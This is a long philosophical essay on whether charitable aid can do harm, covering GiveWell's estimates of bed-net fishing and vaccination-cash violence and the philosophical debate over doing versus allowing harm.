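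Even if Deaton is right about the mechanism, stopping aid might not repair the damage. Temkin observes that the countries in question already have bad governments, so the choice may be whether to help the people who live under them. Deaton seems to expect that without foreign money these governments would have to raise taxes, and that to do so they would have to make their people better off. Temkin calls this a risky and rather cold-hearted bet, but concedes that expected value could favour it. That would be the case if stopping aid had a one-in-five chance of saving ten times as many people over the coming decades as it let die now, though nobody has good evidence for a probability like that.

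### When each gift helps and all of them together harm

A donor could reply to Deaton that her $5,000 will save a child and is too little to make a government neglect its people. Temkin thinks this reasoning is sound for a single donor, but that if all donors follow it, they may together do more harm than good. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he calls such a situation an Each-We Dilemma, in which each person does what is best but the group does worse as a result. For example, each fishing boat earns more by catching more, whatever the other boats do, but if they all do this, the fish eventually run out.

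Fishermen act in their own interest, so it isn't surprising that they end up badly. Temkin claims the same thing can happen to people who all want the best outcome for everybody. He starts from a principle many people find plausible, that it can be better for many people to each bear a small burden than for a few to bear a large one, even if the small burdens add up to more. Suppose an aid group can feed 1,000 people for fifty years or four million people for a week. The second option provides more weeks of food (4 million against 2.6 million), but most people prefer the first, because a week of food changes a life very little.

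He then imagines a woman called Uhuru, who sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer brain damage. If she dives in wearing it, the battery will leak a little poison into the drinking water of a million people. Clark and Pummer (2019), in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, assign the brain damage a burden of 10,000 and the poison a burden of 1 for each of the million drinkers. On Temkin's principle, Uhuru should dive in wearing the watch. But if 30,000 other people face the same choice and do the same, each drinker bears a burden of 30,000, which is worse than 30,000 children each bearing a burden of 10,000.

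Clark and Pummer reject the principle. They imagine ten people, one at each level of well-being from 1 to 10. In a second outcome, the nine worst-off people each gain 2 and the best-off person drops from 10 to 2, so the levels run from 2 to 11. The worst-off person in the second outcome is better off than the worst-off person in the first, and the same is true at every rank. If it doesn't matter who is at which level, the second outcome is clearly better. Under Temkin's principle the first is better, because one person's loss of 8 outweighs nine people's gains of 2 each.

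For a funder who measures net benefit, the disagreement over the principle hardly matters, because such a funder adds up small harms. One battery does a million units of harm to spare a child 10,000, so Uhuru ought to take off her watch, and there is no dilemma. MacAskill relies on this point when he argues that if each gift does more good than harm, counting every tiny effect, then a million gifts do too. He accepts that harms might somehow multiply as gifts accumulate, but sees no evidence of it.

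He reaches his conclusion a little too quickly, because a dilemma can arise even for people who add up all the effects, if the harm comes all at once. Suppose 1,000 donors each give $5,000 to charities in one country, and each gift saves one child. The government's own clinics save 1,200 children a year. Once the charities have received 300 gifts, ministers decide that foreigners are providing enough health care and close the clinics.

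| Gifts made | Children saved by charities | Children saved by government clinics | Total saved | Effect of one more gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | +1 |
| 299 | 299 | 1,200 | 1,499 | −1,199 |
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 | +1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | +1 |

When all 1,000 gifts are made, each donor can correctly estimate that her own gift saves one child, because the other 999 would have kept the clinics shut even if she had kept her money. Yet 200 more children die in the country than would have died without aid.

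Harm that grows faster and faster does not create this trap. Suppose instead that the gifts weaken the clinics gradually, and cause deaths equal to the square of the number of gifts, divided by 800. A thousand gifts then save 1,000 children and cause 1,250 deaths, again a net loss. But the last gift saves one child and causes about 2.5 deaths, so a donor who estimated its effect properly would see that she should keep her money. A donor would choose wrongly only if she treated her gift as the first.

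Real aid resembles the table only if three conditions hold. The government must be doing more good than the aid that replaces it. It must pull back because of the total amount of aid, and stay away when any single donor leaves. It must also be willing to return if enough donors leave, or stopping aid would gain nothing. Very poor places often fail the first condition. In the Ugandan villages without a volunteer, the state provided no health worker for the charity to displace, and the charity's arrival saved lives. The condition is easier to meet if the loss is the clinics a better government would eventually have built, but then the size of the loss is a guess.

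The dilemma also depends on many small donors being unable to act together. A single funder with $5 million could choose the best outcome in the table, which is 299 gifts. Clark and Pummer argue more generally that if people can coordinate on the best outcome, each also does best by playing their part in it. A government aid agency, or an organisation like GiveWell that expects to direct more than $1 billion in a year, is large enough to consider how its whole programme affects a ministry of health.

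In 1972 Singer argued that people may have to give more because others give too little. Temkin points out that Deaton's view implies people may have to give less because others already give so much. Still, Temkin told Clark and Pummer that pursuing effective altruism as an individual is probably both permissible and laudable, though he doubts that it is always the best thing a good person can do.

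### Whether these doubts reach the best health programmes

The aid researcher Terence Wood (2023) writes in *Is it morally wrong to donate to NGOs?* that Temkin's dilemma ultimately depends on the practical question of whether charities' aid does any good. MacAskill's reply to Temkin mostly addresses that question. He objects that Temkin lists possible harms without estimating any of them. Buying goods made in poor countries could cause the same harms, since foreign companies also hire the best workers and bribe officials, but few people conclude that everyone should buy local.

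He gives three reasons why doubts about aid in general tell us little about a charity such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets:

- The sceptics mainly discuss aid from one government to another, and most private donors give to charities.
- They mainly discuss aid for economic growth, and the record in health is far better. The eradication of smallpox, for which foreign donors paid a third of the cost, has saved more than 60 million lives since 1980. Deaton himself wrote that health campaigns have saved millions of lives.
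- A donor can choose the best programme she can find, so the average one is beside the point. Someone who wants to know whether turmeric relieves depression learns very little from the average herbal remedy.

The third reason is the strongest. The first is weaker now, because the Ugandan study, published a year later, found harm from a health programme run by one of the world's most reputable charities. MacAskill accepted that bed-net charities might draw skilled workers from other jobs, hurt local net sellers and help mosquitoes become resistant to insecticide, but he saw no solid case that these harms were significant. However, Deserranno and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic test of how charities affect government services, so the lack of evidence in 2019 mainly reflected a lack of research.

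Still, the study on balance supports his conclusion about net benefit. The charity recruited the government's volunteer in about half the villages that had one, and infant deaths still fell overall. Handing out nets also takes less time than visiting families every week for years, so it probably diverts less from public services. The harm from a grant that saves 1,000 children would have to kill about as many to cancel the benefit, and none of the studies of staffing or violence suggests anything close to that for malaria programmes.

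MacAskill adds that even a donor convinced that all development aid does more harm than good would not be free to spend the money on a bigger house. Singer's argument would still apply, and the donor could use the money to prevent pandemics, reform prisons or keep farm animals out of cages.

The political theorist Theodore Lechterman (2019), in *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, finds Temkin's criticism convincing but thinks the dilemma comes from defining effectiveness too narrowly. A diet of sugar looks excellent if we measure only energy over the next hour, but it isn't an effective diet because it is bad for health. Similarly, a charity that improves health this year but weakens the health ministry over twenty years may not be effective. Randomised trials rarely last long enough to detect such effects, so Lechterman thinks the best use of money now may be research into them.

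His remedy works where donors have left out part of the harm, as in the case where gifts gradually weaken the clinics. It doesn't help the 1,000 donors in the table, whose individual estimates leave nothing out and who need to act together instead.

Lechterman also objects to harms that a count of lives would miss. Communities that depend on foreign money learn to flatter donors and to want what donors want, and he thinks humiliation can disable people as much as illness does. Cash gives donors less control than most aid, but somebody still has to choose who receives it, and people who can rely on foreign cash have less reason to make demands of their own government. He suggests that charities let recipients share in decisions, help communities organise themselves, and run demonstration projects that come under local control after a set time.

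He proposes that effective altruists spend a few years trying to change one of the international rules that keep countries poor, such as the laws that let dictators sell their countries' oil and minerals, or the patents that stop poor countries from making their own medicines. Such a campaign would not hire nurses away from public clinics, but he admits that its benefits would probably come too late for people who are suffering now.

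## Counting side effects: bed nets used for fishing and attacks over vaccination cash

Sceptics of aid often describe harms that are hard to trace to any particular charity, but in 2024 Leif Wenar, the philosopher who had criticised Singer's pond argument, traced two harms to programmes that GiveWell recommends. People were fishing with bed nets meant to stop malaria, and armed men had killed people while looking for cash meant to encourage vaccination. He complained that GiveWell advertised the lives it had saved but not the deaths it had caused.

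Wenar's article in WIRED, *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, appeared as the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to the movement, faced punishment for fraud. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called it one of two "mighty takedowns" of effective altruism published within weeks. Wenar spends much of the article attacking the movement's leaders, but he also compares aid with medicine. Drug companies have to list side effects, and he thought an honest front page for GiveWell would show deaths caused next to lives saved. He didn't conclude that aid fails, since doctors rightly prescribe drugs with known side effects. He objected to people in aid who say that "all they're doing is improving poor people's lives".

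GiveWell answered that its recommendations already allow for side effects, that almost everything in the article was on its website, and that some of the article was misleading or wrong. Wenar had found the killings in GiveWell's report on the vaccination charity. But an evaluator can mention a harm on its website and still leave it out of its estimate. GiveWell's *Putting the problem of bed nets used for fishing in perspective* (2015) responded to a New York Times report that the nets might be emptying fisheries, but GiveWell left fishing out of its model of the nets, along with other effects it thought very small or couldn't interpret.

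After Wenar's article, GiveWell examined the issue again. In April 2024 it commissioned a rapid study from Rethink Priorities, *Impact of mosquito nets on fisheries*, which lists possible benefits of the extra fishing as well as possible harms. GiveWell's own *Analysis of Harms from Fishing with Insecticide-Treated Nets* (2025) estimates the harms at much greater length. GiveWell did this analysis partly because of the criticism and partly because it was planning large grants for nets in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

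### From mosquito nets to child deaths

Fishing with bed nets could indirectly kill children. The nets let people catch more fish, including young ones. If the fishery is already overfished, fewer fish survive to breed, so later catches shrink. Families then eat less protein, and more young children die of malnutrition. GiveWell estimated each of these effects for a campaign that covers a million people, first in a typical area and then in a "hot spot", where everyone who fishes uses the nets and the fishery was already overfished.

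| Step | Typical area | Hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| Fishers who use nets from the campaign | 25% | 100% |
| Allowance for how much these fishers catch, and for their other gear | 40% | 60% |
| Part of the net catch they would have landed anyway with other gear | 60% | 50% |
| Increase in fishing | 4% | 43% |
| Fisheries already overfished | 65% | 100% |
| Fall in later catches, lasting five years | 2% | 35% |
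| Share of protein that comes from fish | 4% | 20% |
| Child deaths from extra malnutrition | 1 | 72 |
| All harm, expressed as child deaths | 2 | 182 |
| All benefit, expressed as child deaths prevented | 882 | 529 |

In a typical area, a quarter of fishers use the nets, and after the 40% allowance the nets account for 10% of the catch. Fishers would have caught 60% of those fish without the nets, so the nets increase fishing by about 4%. GiveWell guesses that in an overfished fishery, later catches fall by half as much as fishing rises. Since 65% of fisheries are overfished, the average fall is about 1.35%. GiveWell then raises this by 65%, to roughly 2%, because the fine mesh catches young fish and the insecticide can kill fish in small ponds. It assumes that people fish with a net for two years and that catches stay low for five years.

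Fish provides about 4% of protein in sub-Saharan Africa. GiveWell guesses that families would replace half of any fish they lost with other food, and that each 1% fall in protein raises acute malnutrition by 0.5%. Losing every fish would therefore raise malnutrition by 1%, and losing 2% of fish would raise it by about 0.02%. A population of one million includes about 165,000 children under five, of whom about 825 die of acute malnutrition each year, or about 4,100 over five years. A 0.02% increase adds about one death. GiveWell doubles this figure to cover lost income and harm to older people, then adds a quarter for chemicals and waste, bringing the total to about two.

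Without nets, 0.54% of the same 165,000 children would die of malaria each year. Nets cut those deaths by 45% and protect each child for the equivalent of 1.1 years, so a campaign prevents about 441 child deaths. Including lives saved among older people and higher earnings in later life doubles the benefit to the equivalent of 882 child deaths prevented.

### Hot spots

In a hot spot, the net benefit falls by about 60%, from about 880 to 347. Most of the fall occurs because families there take the nets off their beds sooner. GiveWell estimates that the nets protect children for only 60% as long as usual, which lowers the benefit by 40%, from 882 to 529. The harm from fishing takes away another 182, or 21% of the original benefit.

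This split matters to anyone who thinks that doing harm is worse than failing to help, because the 40% is help that never reached people and only the 21% is harm done to anyone. The 182 represents 72 child deaths plus lost income and other damage, and the 529 includes about 265 child deaths prevented. In these places, a campaign would cause roughly one child death for every four it prevented.

GiveWell concludes that hot spots are rare. It estimates that 0.3% of people who receive nets ever fish with them, that half of those people live where the practice is widespread, and that 65% of that half are near overfished water. After an adjustment for household size, about 0.3% of households live in a hot spot. If 0.3% of distributions lose 60% of their value and the rest lose about 0.25%, the total loss is a bit under 0.5%.

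### How wrong the estimate could be

Most of the inputs are guesses. GiveWell found nine surveys of fishing with mosquito nets, none of them representative, and the share of fishers who used the nets ranged from about 1% to nearly all. In one area on Lake Tanganyika, more than 80% of households had fished with the nets at some point. The Against Malaria Foundation estimates that people use less than 0.01% of its nets for fishing, but its follow-up surveys don't ask about this, and fishing with these nets is illegal in several countries.

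Evidence about the fish is weaker still. GiveWell knows of no study that compared fish stocks in places with and without net campaigns. In a bay in Madagascar, the weight of fish caught in a given area fell by nearly 60% from 1990 to about 2018, and researchers blamed part of the fall on trawls made from mosquito nets. Fisheries scientists disagree about whether catching small fish depletes a fishery. GiveWell estimated that people in fishing areas would swallow 5% to 25% of the World Health Organization's acceptable daily amount of the insecticide. An unpublished dissertation put the intake above the limit, but GiveWell's staff tried for about an hour to reproduce that calculation and could not.

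Yet in a typical area these weaknesses hardly matter. GiveWell's range from the 25th to the 75th percentile is 0 to 16 for the harm and 400 to 1,200 for the benefit. Even with the harm at the top of its range and the benefit at the bottom, the harm would cancel only 4% of the benefit. At GiveWell's central estimates, the harm would have to be about 400 times larger to cancel the whole benefit.

Hot spots leave much less room for error, because harm three times the estimate would cancel the benefit. GiveWell's range for typical areas allows catches to fall by up to 1.25% for each 1% of extra fishing, instead of 0.5%. Applying that figure to a hot spot raises the harm from 182 to about 455. If the allowance for lost income and older people's health is also at the top of its range, the harm reaches about 680, compared with a benefit of 529. GiveWell thinks it plausible that campaigns do more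 harm than good in hot spots, and also plausible that fishing makes almost no difference there.

The evidence for the protection figure is a little stronger. On Lake Tanganyika, people seemed to keep their nets for about half the usual time. At Mida Creek in Kenya, 92% of households said they fished with old nets, which suggests the nets had already been used over beds for a normal length of time. With harm at 182, a campaign would still do some good if the nets protected children for at least about a fifth of the usual time.

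GiveWell's model also leaves out the food or money that people get from fishing with bed nets, at least at first, which would make the campaigns look better. GiveWell thinks the long-run loss of fish outweighs this gain where fisheries are overfished, and it gives some weight to the fact that many communities have banned the practice. Where fish are plentiful, though, people may simply gain food. The model also omits any suffering of the fish and the harm done by the bans. In North Kivu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, people who fish with bed nets risk 15 to 30 days in prison.

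### The decision to keep funding

GiveWell kept paying for nets. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* records a $96 million grant in December 2024 for campaigns in Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria and Zambia, and in March 2025 GiveWell planned to grant more than $125 million for nets that year. Its calculation supports funding the campaigns as a whole but not a known hot spot, where a campaign that scores 10x elsewhere would score about 4x, below even the lower bar of 6x that GiveWell now uses.

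GiveWell funds the nets anyway because it doesn't know how to find hot spots of net fishing in advance. It intends to ask its partners which places they suspect, and it may test alternatives there, such as spraying insecticide indoors or giving out nets that are less suitable for fishing. Local opinion also matters because the people who lose fish are often the same people the nets protect from malaria. In a part of Zambia where many people fished with bed nets, traditional leaders opposed stopping the distributions. They wanted more education, better enforcement and a scheme to collect old nets.

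Another of GiveWell's reasons is weaker. Its staff wrote that it "feels wrong" to give up clear benefits because of harms they consider highly uncertain, but an expected value already allows for uncertainty. When Noah Haber asked GiveWell to rank programmes cautiously, it replied that marking down uncertain benefits would penalise them twice. By the same reasoning, a harm shouldn't count for less than its expected value merely because nobody has measured it well. This makes little difference when the harm is 2 and the benefit 882, but it would matter a great deal in a hot spot.

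### Killings over vaccination cash

Wenar's other example was New Incentives, a charity that gives cash to caregivers in northern Nigeria when they bring their babies to a clinic for routine vaccinations. GiveWell's report on the charity mentioned armed men attacking places where the cash was kept, and one bandit who killed two people and kidnapped two children while looking for it. Wenar objected that GiveWell had left these deaths out of its calculations.

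Judging what difference they would make requires an estimate of the lives saved. GiveWell gave the main inputs in reply to a reader who suspected that it had overestimated the deaths prevented. Its grants cover about $120 million of the programme's work from 2020 to 2026, which pays for about 6.3 million children at $19 each. About 81% of them would have been vaccinated anyway, a figure GiveWell took from a single state, Bauchi. That leaves about 1.2 million children vaccinated because of the programme, at roughly $100 each. An unvaccinated child in these states has a 3% to 8% chance of dying of a vaccine-preventable disease, and vaccination roughly halves that risk. The programme therefore prevents 18,000 to 48,000 deaths, at $2,500 to $6,700 each.

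One calculation from the 2024 debate used a cost of $4,559 per life saved, which is inside that range, and a hypothetical rate of two killings caused by the programme for every $100,000 donated. The result was a new cost of $4,776, but that is the correct figure for one killing per $100,000, and two would give $5,016. Both rates are far above anything on record. Two killings per $100,000 would mean 2,400 over the whole $120 million.

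| Killings caused by the programme, 2020–2026 | Cost per life saved on balance |
|---|---|
| None | $4,559 |
| 2, as in the incident Wenar described | $4,559.35 |
| 200 | $4,594 |
| 2,400, or two per $100,000 | $5,016 |

The two reported killings add 35 cents to the cost of saving a life, and counting the two kidnappings as if they were deaths would add another 35 cents. The true toll could be higher, since an incident enters the record only if somebody reports it. It could also be lower than the reports suggest, because northern Nigeria is violent and robbers who had not gone after the charity's money might have attacked someone else. But even a hundred times the reported deaths would raise the cost by less than 1%. (All of this assumes that a death caused and a death prevented cancel out, which opponents of net benefit deny.)

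Wenar asked whether a donor who pays for a net deserves all the credit for saving a boy's life, when other people invented the net. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism* replies that two things can both cause the same result. If donors must share credit with inventors, they presumably also share blame with bandits, and to a much greater degree, since the bandits chose to kill. An evaluator can avoid dividing up credit and blame by again asking what benefits and harms would have occurred without the grant.

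### What donors should be told

The arithmetic is a reply to the suggestion that these harms might outweigh the good, but not to the complaint that evaluators are silent about them. Pettigrew (2024), in *Leif Wenar's criticisms of effective altruism*, accepts that evaluators should be open about the harm their programmes do, but denies that this weakens the case for giving. That seems right for both of Wenar's examples. Evaluators can more easily be open about a harm that adds 35 cents to the cost of saving a life, so the small size of these harms is no reason to keep quiet about them.

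It is also not enough to publish the facts somewhere on a website. In *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2024), at first mocked the fishing example as far-fetched. He corrected his post after a reader sent him evidence that people do fish with bed nets. Although he was defending aid, he hadn't heard of a problem that GiveWell had discussed publicly nine years earlier. GiveWell's public list of its mistakes, last updated in November 2025, also includes a continuing failure since 2016 to publish all its relevant research on programmes.

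The front page Wenar asked for would look something like this. At about $5,500 a life, $125 million spent on nets saves about 23,000 people. GiveWell's fishing estimate implies that about 50 children would die of malnutrition as a result, with a plausible range from zero to about 400. A donor who thinks a death caused counts for more than a death prevented needs both numbers, because a single net figure already includes a choice about how to weigh them.

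Many readers would take "deaths caused" to mean that the nets had poisoned children. Printing the 50 next to the 23,000 would also make the two figures look equally reliable, though the 50 is the product of many guesses. The numerical ratings GiveWell gave charities in 2009 and 2010 similarly confused readers about its views. The harm figure would be better placed on the page where a donor decides whether to fund a charity, with its range and a sentence on how the deaths would happen.

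The comparison with medicine also suggests warning people other than donors. A drug leaflet goes to the patient, who runs the risk and can refuse the drug, while GiveWell's front page is for donors, who run no risk. People who fish on Lake Tanganyika, and caregivers and staff at clinics that hold cash, have the best claim to a warning. Wenar wanted aid groups to share power with poor people and answer to them, and a warning on a website for donors would do little to achieve that.

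John Q objected more broadly. He took Wenar's premise to be that aid generally does more harm than good, and replied that unintended consequences prove nothing unless they are shown to be worse than doing nothing. He argued that if the roughly $1 trillion of aid since the end of colonial rule had added only one year to African life expectancy, it would still have added a billion years of life, which would cost at least $50 trillion to gain through medicine in rich countries. He added that a charity that gave coastal villagers proper fishing nets might deplete fish stocks more than the occasional bed net used for fishing.

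A reader of the post pointed out that this misreads Wenar, who says outright that aid can work. The reader took Wenar's target to be a movement that counts benefits on thin evidence and takes little interest in evidence of harm. That charge was fairer to GiveWell in early 2024 than it is now, though it took the criticism to prompt the fuller study. Chris Bertram, who writes for the same blog, pointed out that Wenar's own proposal for fighting poverty, restricting imports from dictatorships that live off oil and minerals, could also have unintended consequences.

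Bertram's point applies whenever a funder compares two programmes but has looked for harm in only one. Suppose two programmes would both score 10x before anyone looked for side effects, and in both the side effects cancel a tenth of the good. If a funder investigates only one, that one will score 9x and the other 10x, and the funder will move money to the programme nobody has examined. This would also discourage charities from recording harm. New Incentives keeps records of security incidents, fraud and spoiled vaccines and shares them with GiveWell, and a charity that lost grants for sharing such records would soon stop keeping them.

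A funder can avoid this by deducting a standard amount for harms it hasn't yet looked for, based on findings from similar programmes, and replacing it with a measured figure when it has one. In the example, the unexamined programme would also lose a tenth and the two would tie. Examining rival programmes equally hard also helps. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* describes a search for gaps in the research on all four of the charities it recommends most highly, and its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reviews past grants, including those to New Incentives.

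In 2026 a GiveWell researcher agreed with an outside critic that GiveWell had spent too little on monitoring its grantees. Since August 2025 GiveWell has made 14 grants for independent checks, some of which fund surveys in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The surveys it describes measure how many people receive and use nets, medicine and vaccines, and in one case how common malaria is. The same interviewers could also ask about thefts, attacks and what happened to old nets.

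## Whether doing harm is worse than allowing it

A donor may read that bed nets prevented 23,000 deaths and that fishing with them caused 50. She can subtract the 50 from the 23,000 only if she thinks causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one. Philosophers have debated this since the 1960s, mostly with invented pairs of cases in which the same number of people die but someone's role in the deaths differs.

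### The classic pairs

In *Killing and Letting Die*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot described two rescues in which a driver is racing to reach five people before the tide drowns them. In Rescue I, he hears of a man in danger somewhere else and has no time to save him as well. In Rescue II, a man who is otherwise safe lies trapped on the narrow road ahead, and the driver can reach the five only by running him over. Both cases are a choice between one death and five, but Foot thought it clear that the driver may leave the man to die in Rescue I and may not run him over in Rescue II.

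She made the same point about medicine. A doctor may refuse a dying patient the whole supply of a scarce drug if a fifth of it would save each of five others. But a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient whose organs would save five people.

One explanation is that the surgeon needs his victim's body, while the doctor gains nothing from the death of the patient who goes without the drug. This fits the doctrine of double effect, a Catholic teaching that people may sometimes bring about as a side effect what they may not aim at. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) tested it with a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but doing so will release deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. His death is no use to anyone, yet she thought making the gas would be wrong. If Foot is right, funders cannot excuse a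 harmful side effect of aid merely by saying nobody wanted it.

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), the American philosopher James Rachels used a pair of cases to argue that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he comes in, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels argued that Jones behaved no better than Smith. He thought most actual killings seem worse than letting someone die because killers usually have worse motives.

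Few people see any moral difference between Smith and Jones, but that may not settle whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Foot replied that they broke different duties, Smith the duty not to injure and Jones the duty to help a child. Breaking either may be equally bad, even though it takes more to override the duty not to injure. Suppose a decent man found his cousin drowning while five other children were drowning next door. He would be permitted to leave his cousin to save the five, but not to drown his cousin to save them.

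Even Shelly Kagan, a leading critic of the distinction, rejects Rachels's inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan thinks the inference assumes that each feature of an act adds a fixed amount to how good or bad it is, when features might combine in some other way. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. She thinks that if killing one of them could bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

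A runaway tram is a harder case for Foot. It is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one. Most people think he may, although he would be killing one person to save five, just as the surgeon would. Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, concluded that something other than the killing must explain why the surgeon's act seems so much worse. Foot answered that the bystander only diverts a fatal sequence of events, whereas the surgeon starts a new one.

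Kamm answers by imagining five people on each track. If killing were no worse than letting die, the bystander would be free to switch the tram or leave it. But clearly he must leave it. So even if he may kill one person to save five, he needs a justification for switching that he would not need for doing nothing.

### Four accounts of the distinction

Kagan and Bennett also raised a deeper objection. Defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm must define it so that it both fits people's judgements and matters morally.

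Simple tests don't separate doing harm from allowing it. Under one test, a person does harm if the harm would not have happened had he never existed. Kagan's counterexample is a king who refuses food to his starving younger brother. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, but the king has only let him die. Asking instead whether the brother would have lived if the king had acted differently doesn't help, because the answer is yes whenever someone lets a person die.

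On Foot's own account, people do harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it, such as a poisoning, or keep that sequence going when it would have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove something that was holding it back. A hard case for Foot is a man who leaps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, which his enemy then takes away. On her account the enemy only let him die, since the fall had already begun, but most people would say the enemy killed him. Samuel Rickless defends the account by arguing that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. He thinks a passer-by who moved the net to catch five other people would be allowing the man to die.

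In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) instead distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. On this view, the enemy who takes away the net kills, because he acts. A doctor who takes one patient off a respirator to save five new arrivals also kills, though most people would say that she lets the patient die.

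Bennett distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how many of the movements a person could have made would have led to the harm. If a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff and John kicks away a rock that would have stopped it, he makes one of the few movements that would lead to its destruction. If he instead fails to put a rock in its path, he makes one of the many movements that would let it fall. Bennett held that John destroys the vehicle only in the first case.

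The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder replied with the case of an assassin who shoots a man while a second assassin stands ready to kill him at the same moment if the first hesitates. The man would have died almost whatever the first assassin did. On Bennett's test, the first assassin therefore only allowed the death, even though he aimed and fired the gun.

Fiona Woollard develops Foot's account by asking whether a person's behaviour is part of the sequence leading to harm or only a condition for it. Pushing a boulder onto someone is part of the sequence, because an unbroken chain of what Woollard calls substantial facts connects the push to the injury. The absence of a barrier is usually only a condition, but it can become part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim, so taking away a man's own safety net would be doing harm.

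Guns pose a problem for Woollard's view. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier. That barrier belongs to the killer, so Woollard needs some other reason to count shooting as doing harm. The book review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) argues that her account may fail to cover some clear cases of doing harm.

These disagreements mostly concern the removal of barriers, so they would not affect every harm from aid. If a health worker gives a child an injection that kills him through a rare reaction, she has done harm on all four accounts. But the accounts disagree about a charity that hires a clinic's only nurse, after which patients die of illnesses she would have treated. If we ignore the nurse's own choice to leave, the charity did harm on Quinn's account, because it acted, and on Bennett's, because few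 of its other options would have led to the deaths. On Foot's account it allowed the deaths, because it removed something that was holding the illnesses back. On Woollard's, whether it did harm probably depends on whether the patients had a claim to the nurse's work.

### Why the difference might matter

Quinn's main argument is about who has authority over a person's body. If others could rightly kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his refusal would count for nothing. Even when his loss was greater than their gain, he would be safe only because of that difference. His body would then seem, in Quinn's words, "to belong to the human community". For it to be his own, his refusal must sometimes prevail even when other people's needs are greater.

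Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that some rights must take priority over others. A rule that protected the upper half of the body before the lower half would also settle conflicts, so the need to settle them doesn't show that rights against injury should take priority over rights to help.

Woollard argues that a body belongs to someone only if others may not impose on it. Others impose on it if they injure it, or if its owner is morally required to use it for their benefit. People therefore need both a constraint against others harming them and a permission, at least sometimes, not to help.

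A consequentialist can reply that a man who dies of malaria has lost the use of his body as completely as a man who has been shot. The main disagreement is over whether the two deaths differ. Only someone who cares about how people treat one another, as well as what happens to them, will see a difference, and nobody has shown that a person who cares only about what happens to people must be mistaken.

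Another defence of the distinction is that without it morality would demand too much. Rachels's *Killing and Starving to Death* cites the philosopher Richard Trammell's example of a man about to spend $5 on a record when the money could feed a starving person. The same is true of his next $5, and the next, so if letting people die were as bad as killing them, he could hardly ever buy a record. Woollard gives a milder example in the 3:16 AM interview *On Doing and Allowing Harm*. She has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but nobody thinks she must justify not running one.

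Rachels accepted that buying the record is wrong. Bennett thought that his own view did not demand so much, because people may give extra weight to their own interests and those of their family and friends. On this view, someone may refuse to help when helping would require too great a sacrifice, but the same excuse must also cover harm that he does. Bennett said that if protecting a career can excuse a man for not bringing others a benefit, then, other things being equal, it can also excuse him for preventing them from getting it.

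That is hard to believe when lives are at stake. In another of Trammell's examples, a thief will steal $1,000 from a man unless the man shoots a stranger. Shooting the stranger seems far worse than refusing to pay $1,000 to save one. Rachels shared this reaction at first, but came to distrust it because in both cases a stranger dies and the man keeps his money. He suspected that people in rich countries believe killing is worse than letting die because they would have to give up far more to save everyone they could than to avoid killing anyone.

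Selfishness may well explain why people feel so little guilt about not giving, but it doesn't explain why they object to driving over the man in Rescue II. Someone who didn't know which of the six he would be, and cared only about himself, would want the driver to keep going, because he would have five chances in six of being among those saved.

### Arguments that it does not matter

Rachels also argued that killing is wrong mainly because the victim loses his life, and that a person whom others let die loses the same thing. He concluded that if the reasons against each are the same, neither can be worse. Rachels admitted that he could not prove there were no other reasons, and Quinn offers one that applies only to killing, namely that the killer overrides the victim's say over his own body.

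In *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality*, Sepielli sets out Bennett's argument that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. On Bennett's account, someone does harm when few of the ways he could have moved would have led to it, and allows harm when most of them would have. Bennett argues that this difference in number makes neither worse than the other. Hardly anyone would dispute that the number is morally unimportant, but the case of the two assassins casts doubt on the claim that it separates doing from allowing. If it doesn't, Bennett has shown only that his own distinction is unimportant, and doing harm could still be worse than allowing it.

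Bennett supported his conclusion with two versions of an example close to real aid. In the first, a village in southern Africa is about to lose its water, and a man who has stayed there could pay for a well with a tenth of his income until he retires, but he keeps his money. In the second, he is about to lose a tenth of his income and sues to replace it with money from a trust fund that would otherwise pay for the well. Bennett asked readers to vary how much the man needs the money and how badly the villagers need the water. He expected them to judge the two versions alike however great each need was, although only the man who sues acts to stop the money from reaching the village.

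The two versions do seem alike, but perhaps only because the man has a claim to the money in both. Suppose instead that he makes up his loss by taking the money the villagers have saved for the well. He gains and the village loses as much as before, but now he is stealing. Bennett thought that fundamental moral philosophy should avoid relying on rights and ownership, so he would have asked why the theft is worse. Woollard's idea of imposition is one answer.

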